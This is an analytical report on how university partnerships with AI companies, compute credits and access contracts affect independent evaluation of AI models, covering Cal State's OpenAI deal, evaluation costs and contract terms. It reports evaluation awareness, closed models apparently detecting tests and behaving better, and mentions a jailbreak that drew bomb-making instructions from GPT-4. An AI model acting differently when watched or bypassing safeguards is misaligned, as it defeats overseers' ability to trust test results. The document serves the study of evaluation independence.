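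In an internal planning document from December 2024, Cal State's leaders described the potential partnership as "a huge branding opp[ortunity]", according to NPR's *This big university system is embracing AI* (2026). A 2025 document with suggested answers to awkward questions defended the lack of competitive bidding by calling the deal "essential for the success of the CSU's AI strategy".

A former student obtained other planning papers through a public records request. Mills Rodrigo (2026) reported in *How Cal State Became Ground Zero for the Fight over AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, that the university was counting on large technology companies to help create an "AI-Empowered CSU". The companies' training sessions and apprenticeships would supply California with graduates skilled in AI.

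Ed Clark, Cal State's chief information officer, told NPR that the planning document showed how thoughtfully the system had chosen a supplier, and that OpenAI had offered the most cost-effective option. He also said that an advisory committee of students, faculty and staff had unanimously recommended renewing the contract. Cal State has since renewed it.

These papers concern teaching, jobs and publicity, not evaluation research. Neither NPR nor Mills Rodrigo describes an official discouraging a test of ChatGPT. The papers are good evidence that the university had the motive critics describe, but they don't show that anyone acted on it.

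Cal State faculty have spoken out. Martha Kenney, a professor at San Francisco State, co-wrote a petition against renewing the OpenAI contract and criticised the contract to both outlets. The system also ran a survey that drew more than 94,000 responses, in which about 65% of students and 59% of faculty were sceptical that AI was benefiting education overall. The survey had no question about whether respondents agreed with spending millions on the contract. That omission is consistent with the critics' account, but it may have a more ordinary explanation.

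The Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto, gets most of its money from governments and about a third from industry. Abdalla and Abdalla say it has stayed largely quiet about ethical problems that its funders cause. This silence is also hard to interpret. They don't claim that the money is necessarily the reason, only that the risk of losing a third of its budget would affect what an institute does in public.

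Institutional interest is easier to trace than a professor's private fear, because administrators have to persuade one another, often in writing. One could look for emails in which administrators ask faculty to delay or soften a finding, or for legal offices that take longer to review critical projects. One could also check whether a university's press office promotes damaging studies of rival models but ignores damaging studies of the partner's models. A Cal State press release about a serious flaw that its own researchers had found in ChatGPT would be strong evidence against the critics.

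### Other funders also steer research

Defenders of partnerships reply that every funder steers research, so no evaluator is independent if independence requires money without any influence. Government agencies choose topics, foundations have favourite causes, and Whittaker's historical example of a funder shaping research is the American military. A single grant can also combine public and company money, as in the $20 million programme on fairness in AI that Amazon sponsored with the National Science Foundation.

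The critics answer that evaluators usually aren't testing the government or foundation that funds them. A foundation may prefer studies of bias to studies of bioweapons, but it doesn't lose sales when a chatbot does badly in either. It is also easier to replace than the developer of a closed model, because an evaluator who antagonises the developer can't get the same model from a competitor. Timnit Gebru, a former Google researcher, set up an independent AI institute with $3.7 million from five foundations. According to Biometric Update's *Big Tech control over AI research*, she planned to turn to other philanthropies if the institute's work antagonised one of them.

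This answer works for most grants, but the distinction isn't always clear. The Center for AI Safety's cluster now accepts new outside applicants only if they hold grants from Schmidt Sciences, which was co-founded by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Governments also buy AI systems. If a state agency used a chatbot to answer questions about benefits, a state university that tested the chatbot with state money would have a conflict much like that of a lab using OpenAI's credits to test ChatGPT.

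## The case that control and contract terms decide the effect

A third view holds that a partnership's effect on independent evaluation depends on who controls the resources and on what terms. On this view, arrangements called partnerships have too little in common for anyone to say whether they help or harm in general. Michigan's agreement with OpenAI splits control, since the university can spend the computing money with any supplier but OpenAI can withdraw the API credits.

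Two African projects studied by Adan and colleagues suggest that control can matter more than the amount of compute. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, used about 20 hours of GPU time, paid for by a Hewlett Foundation grant, to find out how much recorded speech a speech-recognition system needs. Lelapa AI, a South African company, used eight high-end GPUs, provided through free Microsoft credits, to build and test a language model. Adan and colleagues rated Sunbird's independence as high but Lelapa's as partial, because Microsoft could have withdrawn the credits.

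### Control over the test and control over the resources

Adan and colleagues place their definition of independence within a framework called PAAI, which stands for power, access, adequacy and independence. Power concerns who makes decisions. Access concerns the terms on which evaluators get resources, such as eligibility, duration and renewal. An adequate evaluation is rigorous enough for its purpose and suits the place where people will use the model.

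The framework divides power into two kinds. Design authority is control over the test itself. Those who set the rules, such as what counts as harm and how to score the answers, have a stronger form of it than those who only add tasks, data or languages under other people's rules. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing, data, funding and model access that the test needs, including the power to withdraw them. An evaluator can have both kinds, either one or neither, which makes four possible configurations.

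| Configuration | Who designs the evaluation | Who controls the resources | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Mostly others, though the evaluator may contribute tasks or data | Others | Kenya's AI safety institute in the July 2025 joint exercise |
| Dependent innovation | The evaluator | Others, or the evaluator has no resources to run tests | AfroBench, a benchmark covering 64 African languages |
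| Constrained independence | The evaluator | The evaluator, at least partly, but with too little money or staff to expand or continue | Sunbird AI |
| Execution without design | Others | The evaluator | The EU AI Office in the July 2025 joint exercise |

Adan and colleagues count grants as under the evaluator's control and credits as partly under it, but they don't seem to treat credits consistently. They count Lelapa's credits as partial control and note that its venture funding gave it some protection. They count the infrastructure for three benchmarks from the Masakhane research community as external, although those benchmarks also relied on credits. This may be because Lelapa used its credits to rent processors for a model it owned, while the Masakhane teams needed access to companies' own models.

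### Twelve projects and three joint exercises

Adan and colleagues searched for African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025. They found more than 200 candidate sources, assessed 47 in detail and kept 12 projects. Three researchers independently rated each project using public documents, then discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus.

In six of the projects, Africans led the design and the team ran models. The three Masakhane benchmarks and Lelapa reached partial independence. Only Sunbird and SAfriSenti, a South African project on detecting sentiment in tweets, reached high independence, and both teams controlled their resources as well as their design. SAfriSenti had no dedicated funding and used university computers, paid cloud services and volunteers. No project whose team controlled the design but not the infrastructure reached more than partial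 independence.

Some evaluation studies need little hardware. Researchers in Barcelona used a single consumer-grade GPU to test an image model on fetal ultrasound scans from hospitals in five African countries. The hospitals could probably have found a similar machine, but they lacked the expertise and institutional backing to run the study. Ten of their clinicians and researchers received credit only for collecting images.

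A shortage of money might explain these patterns. To check, Adan and colleagues recorded what all ten members of the international network of AI safety institutes did in its three joint exercises. Most of these institutes are in rich countries. In every exercise, the lead institutes also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Only Kenya and Canada had no record of running a model in any exercise. Canada is rich, so a shortage of money can't be the whole explanation, though Canada may have preferred to work on translation and analysis.

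The main finding is partly true by definition. Adan and colleagues include the ability to run and repeat tests in their definition of independence, so an evaluator who controls the machines will score higher. They acknowledge this, and call the result a documented pattern, not a statistical one. The ratings also measure what evaluators could do, not whether their findings were more critical. All four teams with partial independence published independently, which suggests that reliance on credits threatened their ability to continue more than their freedom to publish.

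The two projects with high independence also differ from the tests that matter most for AI safety. Sunbird tested models that it had trained, and the SAfriSenti team adapted existing ones. None of the 12 projects combined high independence with a test of a company's closed model, so the study can't show that owning more machines makes an evaluator more independent of such a model's developer.

### How far this applies to American public universities

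Adan and colleagues did not rate the independence of any American university. Their study includes one public university, Georgia Tech, which worked with Google Research on a test of cultural bias in medical AI models. They examined who held authority over an evaluation that used African knowledge, so they did not assess how independent Georgia Tech was of Google. They plan to apply the framework to evaluators in high-income countries, but for now any conclusion about American campuses is an inference.

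The findings about credits probably carry over best, because companies offer similar programmes to American academics. Adan and colleagues looked at the published terms of the programmes their 12 projects had used. None offered long-term access that renewed automatically, so researchers had to apply again. None of the commercial programmes made public its rules on what researchers could publish.

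The findings about infrastructure apply less well to American state universities, which usually have their own clusters, salaried faculty and lawyers, so losing one company's credits is less likely to end a research programme. Their professors also usually choose their own methods, whereas Kenya's institute worked under rules that others had set. In PAAI's terms, an American lab is likely to have constrained independence when it tests open-weight models on its own machines, and to be closer to dependent innovation when it tests closed ones.

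### One lab under both sets of rules

Suppose a state university lab owns eight GPUs and has a year of credits from the developer of a closed model, with no restriction on topic. It wants to run the Vietnamese chemistry test. The lab has design authority because it writes the questions and decides how to score the answers. Its GPUs can run an open-weight model to score the replies, and other open-weight models to compare on the same questions. But they can't run the closed model, so the lab has only partial infrastructure authority and partial independence. If the developer closed the account halfway through, the lab would keep the replies it had collected but couldn't finish the test or repeat it on the next model.

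AEF-1 is a standard for judging a single evaluation. Stosz, Elmgren, Foster and colleagues wrote it for the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of organisations that test AI systems. Transluce, the nonprofit that founded and chairs the forum, describes it on its *Governance* page as "a standard and checklist" and dates it to December 4, 2025. METR, a nonprofit that tests leading companies' models, says in its *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) that its staff contributed. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and helped develop AEF-1, groups the standard's conditions under five headings.

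According to Adan and colleagues, an evaluator needs open-ended querying, enough computing for repeated and exploratory tests, and enough time. The lab meets the minimum, and $1,000 in credits would pay for running its test six times. SecureBio also asks developers for versions of a model without safety filters, to see what the model could do if someone bypassed them. An ordinary account wouldn't include those versions, so the lab could measure how the product behaves but not what it can do without the filters.

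The evaluator must also minimise conflicts of interest. Kalkar and colleagues write that, under AEF-1, people should not help test a company's models if they or their immediate family directly own equity in it. SecureBio discloses its funding and refuses any that depends on its results, a rule that the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) also sets for assessors inside AI companies. The lab should therefore disclose its compute credits. Bak-Coleman writes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. If so, a doctoral student about to join the developer could still pass it.

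Analytic autonomy, the third heading, means control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of the results. Whether a lab has it depends on the terms of its compute credits. The lab would lack this autonomy if the developer had to approve its questions or could rewrite its conclusions.

The fourth heading is transparent methods and results. SecureBio reports the model's version, settings and tools, and how long SecureBio had access to it. The lab could report the same details without anyone's help, but other researchers couldn't repeat the test exactly once the developer had retired that version.

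Finally, the lab should protect sensitive information, so it shouldn't publish working chemistry instructions. SecureBio withholds hazardous material and lets developers identify confidential business information, but developers can't remove a finding because it is unfavourable.

The lab could therefore meet AEF-1's minimum conditions this year and still have no guarantee that it can test next year's model. Adan and colleagues likewise point out that temporary access can be enough for one evaluation without guaranteeing access for the next.

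The lab would be more independent if a foundation grant paid for ordinary access to the model, because it wouldn't need to please the developer to get credits. But the developer could still close the account, so the rule that counts a grant as the evaluator's own resource seems too generous here. If the lab instead tested an open-weight model on its own GPUs, it would control both the test design and the resources, but it would learn about a different model.

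### Fear of what happens after the contract

A professor can still worry about renewal when the contract terms are good. Bak-Coleman, who also co-wrote the paper on industrial selection, argues that AEF-1 can't prevent companies from using future access to influence current evaluations. In an invented example, an evaluator with a job offer from the company he is testing fears that it will never hire him or invite him back unless his report is glowing, so he decides to write a favourable one.

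Bak-Coleman (2026) is also sceptical of the organisations behind the standard, and argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many of the forum's 12 members have close ties to the industry through their funders and staff. Adan and colleagues have a milder concern, that the main writers of such standards already have the infrastructure needed to meet them.

A contract could forbid the developer from cutting off the lab during the year, but the developer could still decline to offer more credits afterwards. Longer terms would help somewhat. With three years of guaranteed credits, a professor who published a damaging paper in the first year would still have two years of access, which might be enough for a doctoral student to finish a thesis. But each renewal, though less frequent, would be worth three times as much, so the professor would have more to lose if the developer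 refused it.

A better reply is to take the decision about renewal away from the company under test. Kalkar and colleagues propose this for the organisations that would verify AI systems. They compare the current market to the credit rating market before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid agencies to rate their securities. A bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another, so the agencies had a reason to be lenient. Evaluators have a similar incentive when AI companies choose and pay them.

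Under their proposal, the law would require AI companies to pay into a common fund. A separately governed administrator would choose evaluators from those who bid by submitting test plans. A company could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest or without the right qualifications, but could not pick its own.

The administrator would pay in stages, for example when the evaluator finished collecting data and when it submitted the final assessment. Evaluators would earn no more for a favourable result or for finding more failures. The administrator wouldn't need to see the findings, and Kalkar and colleagues think that seeing them could threaten its impartiality. Part of the fund would be a reserve for repeat tests and responses to incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto its use.

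Parts of this have precedents. American public companies must pay fees that fund the board overseeing their auditors, and since 1992 drug companies have paid fees towards the government's review of their products. The closest precedent for university research is probably the Health Effects Institute, which studies the effects of air pollution with joint funding from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. Its research and review committees assess projects independently of the sponsors and of each other.

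The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) also calls for a body to accredit and fund evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that leading AI companies pool their money, starting with the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A voluntary pool would weaken the link between each company and its tester, but the companies could stop contributing. Kalkar and colleagues see this problem in the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's decisions about content on its platforms. Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board, which still relies on Meta for further money.

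A university could apply the principle behind Kalkar and colleagues' fund to API credits for professors, although the fund was not designed for that purpose. A company would contribute to a pool, and a committee with no company representatives would decide which labs received credits and which awards to renew, whereas at Michigan OpenAI helped choose the projects. A company contributing to the pool could still end the whole programme, but this would affect every lab in it and be much more conspicuous than not renewing one professor's award.

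A common fund would do less to secure access to closed models. Kalkar and colleagues want a neutral authority to make binding decisions when companies and evaluators disagree over access to information, but many of the bodies in their plan, including the fund's administrator, don't exist yet or have no mandate for this work.

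## Whether compute is the real bottleneck

Supporters and critics of these partnerships mostly agree that academics are short of computing power. That shortage is the main obstacle to some kinds of independent evaluation, but not to those that depend on credits or a developer's permission. A university that gets more compute from any source should produce more of the first kind.

### What each kind of evaluation needs

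Benchmark runs and red-teaming need little more than a way to send the model requests. Agent tests also give the model tools, such as a web browser or command line, and a task with many steps. In fine-tuning tests, researchers train the model further and check whether its safeguards survive, as the group that retrained Llama 2 did. Interpretability research examines a model's internals to explain its behaviour. In a review of internal practice, outsiders read a company's training records, test results and safety decisions to judge whether its claims are justified.

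| Kind of evaluation | Open-weight model on a campus cluster | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark run | Possible if the model fits in the GPUs' memory | Needs credits or cash, often a small amount |
| Agent test | Possible, but long runs occupy the GPUs for longer | Needs credits or cash, sometimes thousands of dollars |
| Red-teaming | Possible | Needs credits or cash, and an account that stays open |
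| Fine-tuning test | Possible, with more memory than running the model takes | Possible only if the developer offers fine-tuning, and within its limits |
| Interpretability | Possible | Needs the developer's agreement |
| Review of internal practice | Needs the developer's records | Needs the developer's records |

Running an open-weight model on a university cluster also removes a risk from red-teaming, because the developer can't suspend the researchers' access. Published weights don't make an internal review possible, because researchers can't learn from them what the company's staff knew when they released the model.

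Some evaluations need both GPUs and API credits. *ResearchGym* (2026) is a benchmark in which AI agents try to do machine-learning research. A full run can cost more than $300 in API credits for the agent, plus about $360 in GPU time for its experiments. A lab with a large cluster but no API credits couldn't use it to test a closed model.

### The cost of one agent test

Companies charge for their models by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. The cost of a test on a closed model is roughly:

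cost = tasks × repeats × tokens per run × price per token

Suppose a lab runs an agent five times on each of 500 tasks, and each run uses 200,000 tokens at $5 per million. The 2,500 runs would use 500 million tokens and cost $2,500. The $5 price is an illustrative average, because companies charge less for the text a model reads than for the text it writes.

OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application* doesn't allow renewals, and its $1,000 maximum would cover 40% of this test. One of Texas A&M's $5,000 awards would pay for two such tests, if they counted as AI literacy. If the lab spent nothing on people, a small Michigan grant would pay for about a dozen after overhead.

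The lab could fit the test into $1,000 by cutting the number of tasks from 500 to 200. The result would be less certain, because the tasks are only a sample of those someone might give the agent. With n tasks and a success rate of p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). At a 50% score, it is about 2.2 percentage points for 500 tasks and 3.5 for 200. The 95% range, about two standard errors either way, widens from roughly 46–54% to 43–57%.

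The loss matters more when the lab compares two models. If it tested each on a separate sample of tasks, it would need a gap of about 6 points to rule out chance with 500 tasks, and about 10 points with 200. An 8-point rise in harmful behaviour would therefore be detectable with 500 tasks but could be chance with 200. Giving both models the same tasks usually reduces the gap needed.

Rare behaviour is even harder to measure. If an agent does something dangerous on 1% of tasks, a single pass through 200 tasks has about a 13% chance of missing it. With 500 tasks, the chance is below 1%.

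The lab could instead keep all 500 tasks and run each one twice, which also costs $1,000. This hardly changes the standard error if the agent tends to succeed or fail at the same tasks every time. But two runs per task give the lab a poor idea of the agent's reliability. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article by members of a coalition of evaluation researchers, performance on one customer-service benchmark can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent has to succeed in all eight runs.

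### What large evaluations have cost

The best public accounts of evaluation costs come from a project based at Princeton, a private university. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 runs of agents built on nine models, across nine benchmarks in coding, science, customer service and web use, at a total cost of about $40,000.

This averages about $1.84 and 115,000 tokens per attempt, or $16 per million tokens. At that price, the $2,500 test would cost $8,000. The average was high partly because it included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which cost $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written.

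The cost of one evaluation ranged from an average of $13 on the cheapest benchmark to more than $450 on the most expensive, Online Mind2Web. Xue and colleagues built that benchmark, a set of 300 web tasks, at Ohio State and Berkeley. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that running Opus 4.1 on it would cost about $20,000, so they tested a cheaper Claude model instead. In this case, a lack of money stopped an independent test of a leading model.

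OpenAI gave the project credits to evaluate OpenAI's models, while foundations and Princeton provided funding. The project therefore comes close to the case missing from the argument for partnerships, a published test of a developer's models using that developer's credits. The team found agents that booked flights with the wrong credit card and agents that looked up a benchmark's answers online. But OpenAI's models were fairly accurate for their price, so the project doesn't show what happens after a damaging result. The acknowledgements list no credits from Anthropic, whose model the team left out of the most expensive test. Credits could affect which models are tested most fully even if the donor asks for nothing.

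Evaluators can improve a test without spending more. On Online Mind2Web, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded 42% of the time for $171, and one using Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 40% of the time for $1,577. Much of the difference came from the scaffold, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools. In 21 of 36 comparisons, paying for more reasoning didn't make the agent more accurate. A careful evaluator can therefore save a lot of money. But an evaluator who wants to know the most harm a model can do may have to try several expensive setups to find the strongest.

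More recent figures vary widely. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight of the Princeton project's benchmarks at roughly $800. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one pass through a set of software tasks costs a few hundred dollars for recent leading models. *cua-speedrun* (2026) gives $4,000 for a benchmark of long computer-use tasks. Hugging Face estimates about $9,500 for one agent on PaperBench, which asks agents to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Repeating the whole Princeton exercise eight times would cost about $320,000.

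Researchers can cut these costs by shrinking some question-and-answer benchmarks 100-fold or more while still ranking the models in nearly the same order. For agent benchmarks, Hugging Face puts the cost reduction at only 2- to 3.5-fold. *EarlyEval* uses a program trained to predict from an agent's first steps whether it will succeed, so that the evaluator can stop the run early. These methods suit evaluators who want a ranking, but they are riskier for safety tests, where the important event may be rare and come near the end of a long run.

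Hugging Face also proposes that evaluators publish their full records so that others don't have to pay for the same runs. Kapoor and colleagues published theirs, so a researcher with no budget could search them for more credit-card mistakes, though not for mistakes by models released since.

According to the same article, academic groups now run out of money before they run out of technical ability. That judgement is based on prices, not a survey, and the Princeton project only partly supports it, because the researchers' labour probably cost more than the computing. The $40,000 computing cost would pay for perhaps a year of a graduate student's time, but the paper has about 30 co-authors, who had to build a system to run hundreds of virtual machines at once. Before that system existed, setting up a single benchmark could take one person a week.

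### Falling prices and longer tasks

If AI is getting much cheaper, these costs might soon stop mattering. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026, for the research group Epoch AI) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a 75% score on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. If costs kept falling 13-fold a year, the $2,500 test would cost less than $200 after one year.

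Evaluators can't get most of that saving. The price of a score falls mainly because newer, cheaper models reach it, and a buyer who only wants correct answers can switch to one of them. Someone testing whether a particular closed model is dangerous has to keep using that model. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found only one change in the price of an existing closed model in their data. Exceptions include OpenAI's o3, whose price fell by 80% after release.

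Gundlach and colleagues found that from April 2024 to November 2025, the price of a given level of performance fell about 5- to 10-fold a year. But the cost of running the best available model rose 3- to 18-fold, because newer models were larger and used more tokens to reason. The overall cost of running a benchmark stayed about the same or increased.

In the worked example, the test would still cost $2,500 if the price fell from $5 to $1 per million tokens but each run grew from 200,000 to 1 million tokens.

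The evidence on agents is limited. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) reports that the benchmarks in the Epoch estimate cover mathematics, science and games, so none consists of long agent tasks. Gundlach and colleagues had only 21 price observations for their software benchmark, and they say these are also consistent with no improvement in price for a given score. They left out newer and longer agent benchmarks, but consider the cost of running them increasingly prohibitive. So far, the cost of longer tests seems to have offset most of what evaluators of the newest models might have saved from cheaper tokens.

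Short tests, such as the Vietnamese chemistry test that cost $150 in the earlier example, don't need a long chain of actions. Cheaper models also reduce the cost of scoring answers and searching through records, even when the model under test costs as much as before.

### Idle processors on academic clusters

Evaluating open-weight models depends on whether academics can get GPUs. The typical academic in the 2024 survey had only a few, but the National Research Platform, a large free network, had hundreds to spare. Its 82 institutions share computing equipment with academic researchers and students. CENIC AIR, the California network, contributes about three-quarters of the platform's GPUs.

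According to CENIC, an average of 800 of the platform's 1,465 GPUs were in use each day in 2025, which left more than 600 free. Over 24 hours, 600 GPUs provide 14,400 GPU-hours. A full pass of ResearchGym takes about 360 GPU-hours, so in principle the GPUs left idle in one day could supply the GPU time for 40 passes.

But the idle GPUs may not suit the tests evaluators want to run. An open-weight model with 400 billion parameters needs at least ten 80-gigabyte GPUs just to hold it, with fast connections between them. The platform's GPUs are spread over 126 data centres, and CENIC doesn't give the size of the idle ones or say how many share a machine. If hundreds of idle GPUs are scattered one or two to a machine, each could run a 10-billion-parameter model, which needs about 20 gigabytes, but they would be little use for the largest models.

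The average may also overstate the spare capacity. It doesn't show busy days, and it is based on the GPUs that researchers requested. The total of 1,465 is a 2026 figure, so the platform may have been smaller during 2025. CENIC also wants more campuses to join, which gives it a reason to emphasize spare capacity.

Even so, the figures are good evidence that a shortage of GPUs doesn't explain every missing evaluation. A professor at California State University, Northridge used 13,000 GPU-hours in 2025 to train a model that cleans up noisy images, and never needed more than five GPUs at once. An undergraduate at Cal Poly Humboldt used 2,200 GPU-hours to classify immune cells in the brain. Many tests of smaller open-weight models would need less GPU time than either project.

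None of the campus projects that CENIC describes is an AI evaluation. CENIC picked them to show how many fields use the network, so evaluators may be using it too. If they aren't, the reason could be a lack of staff, interest or awareness that the GPUs are available.

### How well open-weight models stand in for closed ones

Idle GPUs are more valuable to evaluators if the open-weight models that can run on them resemble closed models. Open-weight models are now only months behind in capability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long they took to match closed models' scores. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

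Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives similar figures for September. Open-weight models trailed closed models by an average of about four months on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and Mozilla estimated a lag of 4.4 months from data on how long a task AI can complete. With that lag, closed models could handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. If a closed model completes half of the tasks that take a person 12 hours, an open-weight model would complete half of those that take about seven hours. Mozilla promotes open-source AI, so it has an interest in a small gap, but its estimate is close to Epoch's.

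For many research questions, a lag of three or four months hardly matters. A lab can use an open-weight model to test whether a new way of detecting deception works at all, or to measure how easily further training removes a safeguard. It can also develop an attack on an open-weight model and then try it on a closed one through an ordinary account. The results also matter in their own right because people use open-weight models.

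The lag is a bigger problem when researchers want to know whether AI has just become able to do something dangerous. Closed models will usually gain that ability first, and the public may have been using it for months before a campus lab can study it on its own machines.

These comparisons are also limited to capability, and two models with the same score can behave very differently. Whether a model refuses a request for chemistry instructions depends on its training and the filters around it. Mozilla notes that the scores for two leading closed products, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's Sol, are for "deployed systems with fallbacks", which presumably means another model can take over some requests. Researchers would learn very little about how often ChatGPT refuses from a Vietnamese chemistry test on Kimi.

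### Access that compute cannot buy

Some closed models can detect when they are being tested, and may behave better as a result. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models for deception, calls this evaluation awareness and argues that outside evaluators need deeper access, including white-box access, to deal with it.

More compute can't solve the problem of a model behaving well because it recognizes a test. If a lab increases its black-box test from 500 tasks to 50,000, the standard error at a 50% score falls from 2.2 percentage points to about 0.2, but the lab has only measured the model's behaviour during tests more precisely. With white-box access, researchers could look for signs inside the model that it has recognized the test, though they might not find any.

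Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) made a broader version of this argument before evaluation awareness became such a concern. It says that looking inside a model helps explain its behaviour and gives more confidence in claims that the model is safe.

Apollo Research proposes that an outside group examine a developer's training runs and publish only its conclusion, to protect the company's secrets. Apollo would be an obvious candidate for this work, so it isn't neutral about whether the work is needed. It concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs than an outsider could learn. A university might have useful specialists, but its computing cluster wouldn't give them access to the developer's records.

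In *Evaluation Awareness*, the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) reports a similar shortage among specialist evaluators, writing that Apollo, METR and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation lack the time and model access for rigorous testing. These organizations probably have more resources for evaluation than most university labs, which suggests that university labs with more resources would face the same limits.

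Compute can make up for some of the time that outside reviewers lack. Before a release, they may get no access, less than a week, or more than 20 working days. Kapoor and colleagues reduced weeks of work to hours by running tests on hundreds of virtual machines at once, so a team with enough money could fit a large set of existing tests into a few days. The team would still need time to read the results, notice anything odd and write a new test to explain it.

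## What the access contracts allow and forbid

Even a lab that can pay to test a closed model has to accept the developer's terms. OpenAI's agreement with Cal State, which both sides signed on January 17, 2025, is public. It forbids users to bypass the model's safeguards, with no exception for research. It doesn't ban benchmarking or give OpenAI the right to review papers before publication, a right that research sponsors often get.

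The contract is mainly a software purchase agreement. Cal State's chief procurement officer signed it, and its 32 pages cover data security, insurance, disability access and drug-free workplaces. None of its clauses deals specifically with academic research. Cal State had a chance to raise the subject, because both sides agreed to spend the first 60 days working in good faith on any extra terms the university needed.

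Little of the deal was for research, judging by the order form at the end of the contract. Cal State paid $16.92 million for 18 months of ChatGPT Edu, which came with free API credits of $1,500 a month for the first six months and $3,000 a month for the following year. The credits total $45,000, or about 0.3% of the price. At the higher rate, a month's credits would pay for 20 runs of the $150 Vietnamese chemistry test, or one $2,500 agent test, for a system of 22 campuses (Local News Matters, 2026). Cal State could buy more API use at OpenAI's listed prices.

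### Which rules apply

OpenAI's Usage Policies, the company's list of forbidden uses, still apply to Cal State's researchers under the university's contract. Clause 2.1 makes the online terms that people usually click to accept when they open an OpenAI account "null and void" for Cal State, but clause 18.1 makes "the OpenAI Policies" part of the contract. Under the contract's definitions, these include the Usage Policies, the Sharing and Publication Policy, and separate terms for particular services.

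Most likely, clause 2.1 cancels only the terms individual users accept by clicking, and the named policies still apply because the university agreed to them in a signed contract. Otherwise, clause 3.3(a), which bans any use that violates OpenAI's policies, would refer to policies that didn't apply.

The definitions also limit the applicable policies to the version in effect on the date of the agreement, the latest order form or the latest renewal, whichever came last. OpenAI therefore can't tighten the rules for Cal State just by editing a web page, unless the university starts using a newly added service. This protects a lab that has planned a year-long study, but only until the next renewal.

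If the documents conflict, the terms for particular services override the agreement, which overrides the other policies. A researcher therefore can't rely on a permission in the Sharing and Publication Policy to do something the agreement bans.

### An accuracy benchmark

Suppose a Cal State professor wants to know how often ChatGPT answers nursing students' questions correctly. The professor asks the model 500 exam questions five times each, scores the answers and publishes the results.

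Cal State's contract with OpenAI allows a professor to benchmark the model and publish the results. Cal State owns the model's answers under clause 4.1, and the confidentiality terms restrict what OpenAI can do with them, not what the professor can publish. Clause 4.3 makes the university solely responsible for checking that the answers are accurate and suitable for its purposes, so a benchmark is arguably part of what Cal State agreed to do. OpenAI's current *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on November 20, expressly allow "model evaluation and benchmarking".

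The professor would still have to run the test carefully. Clause 3.3(f) bans extracting data except in ways the services permit, so a script that copied answers from ChatGPT's web page might break the contract. Clause 3.3(i) bans getting around usage limits, which can be too low for heavy use. At UC Davis, for example, each ChatGPT Edu account includes 100 credits a week for advanced models and other extra features. The API is safer for 2,500 questions. OpenAI usually deletes API data within 30 days, so the lab would have to save its own copy of the answers.

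The API may also be more private than a university's ChatGPT workspace. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), the university's administrators may be able to read, share and remove content in the workspace. A professor testing the chatbot might not want the office that bought it to see the test.

Cal State can request OpenAI's latest security audit report once a year but must keep it confidential. The contract's audit rights cover security, records and spending, so they wouldn't give a researcher access to OpenAI's own tests of the model's behaviour.

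### A jailbreak study

Under clause 3.3(h), users may not "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". This would forbid a Cal State study like the one in which Zico Kolter's group used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards, to get bomb-making instructions from GPT-4.

Clause 3.3 largely repeats the restrictions in OpenAI's standard services agreement. An older version of that agreement, the *Business Terms*, had similar bans on copying models and building competitors. It had no clause about bypassing safeguards, although customers still had to follow the Usage Policies. OpenAI seems to have added an explicit ban on bypassing safeguards later, and Cal State accepted it along with most of the other standard restrictions.

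Clause 3.3(d), on reverse engineering, restricts attempts to extract a model or discover the "underlying components" of OpenAI's systems, except where the law doesn't allow such a restriction. A researcher who used a model's replies to work out its size or hidden instructions might therefore break the contract, even if the replies contained nothing dangerous.

The Vietnamese chemistry test is harder to classify. The questions are plain requests with no trick to defeat the safeguards, so clause 3.3(h) probably doesn't apply. But OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), effective October 29 of that year, banned "unsolicited safety testing" as well as "circumventing our safeguards". The current version contains both bans and doesn't define unsolicited safety testing. Measuring how often a model gives out dangerous chemistry instructions is surely safety testing, and OpenAI didn't ask for it, so on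 a plain reading the policies forbid the test.

OpenAI may have meant to ban only attacks on its systems, since the ban is in a list of harmful uses that also includes fraud-like and violent activities, and the same document allows research and model evaluation. A definition from OpenAI would settle the question, but for now a researcher would have to guess where evaluation ends and safety testing begins.

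Some questions that worry Cal State's faculty are close to that line. Martha Lincoln, an anthropology professor at San Francisco State, told Local News Matters that ChatGPT is "suspected to be very dangerous to a percent of its users". A colleague could test this by writing messages from imaginary students in distress and recording how often the chatbot replied with harmful advice. A psychologist might call this a test of accuracy, but OpenAI could call it unsolicited safety testing.

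### What the 2026 renewal may have changed

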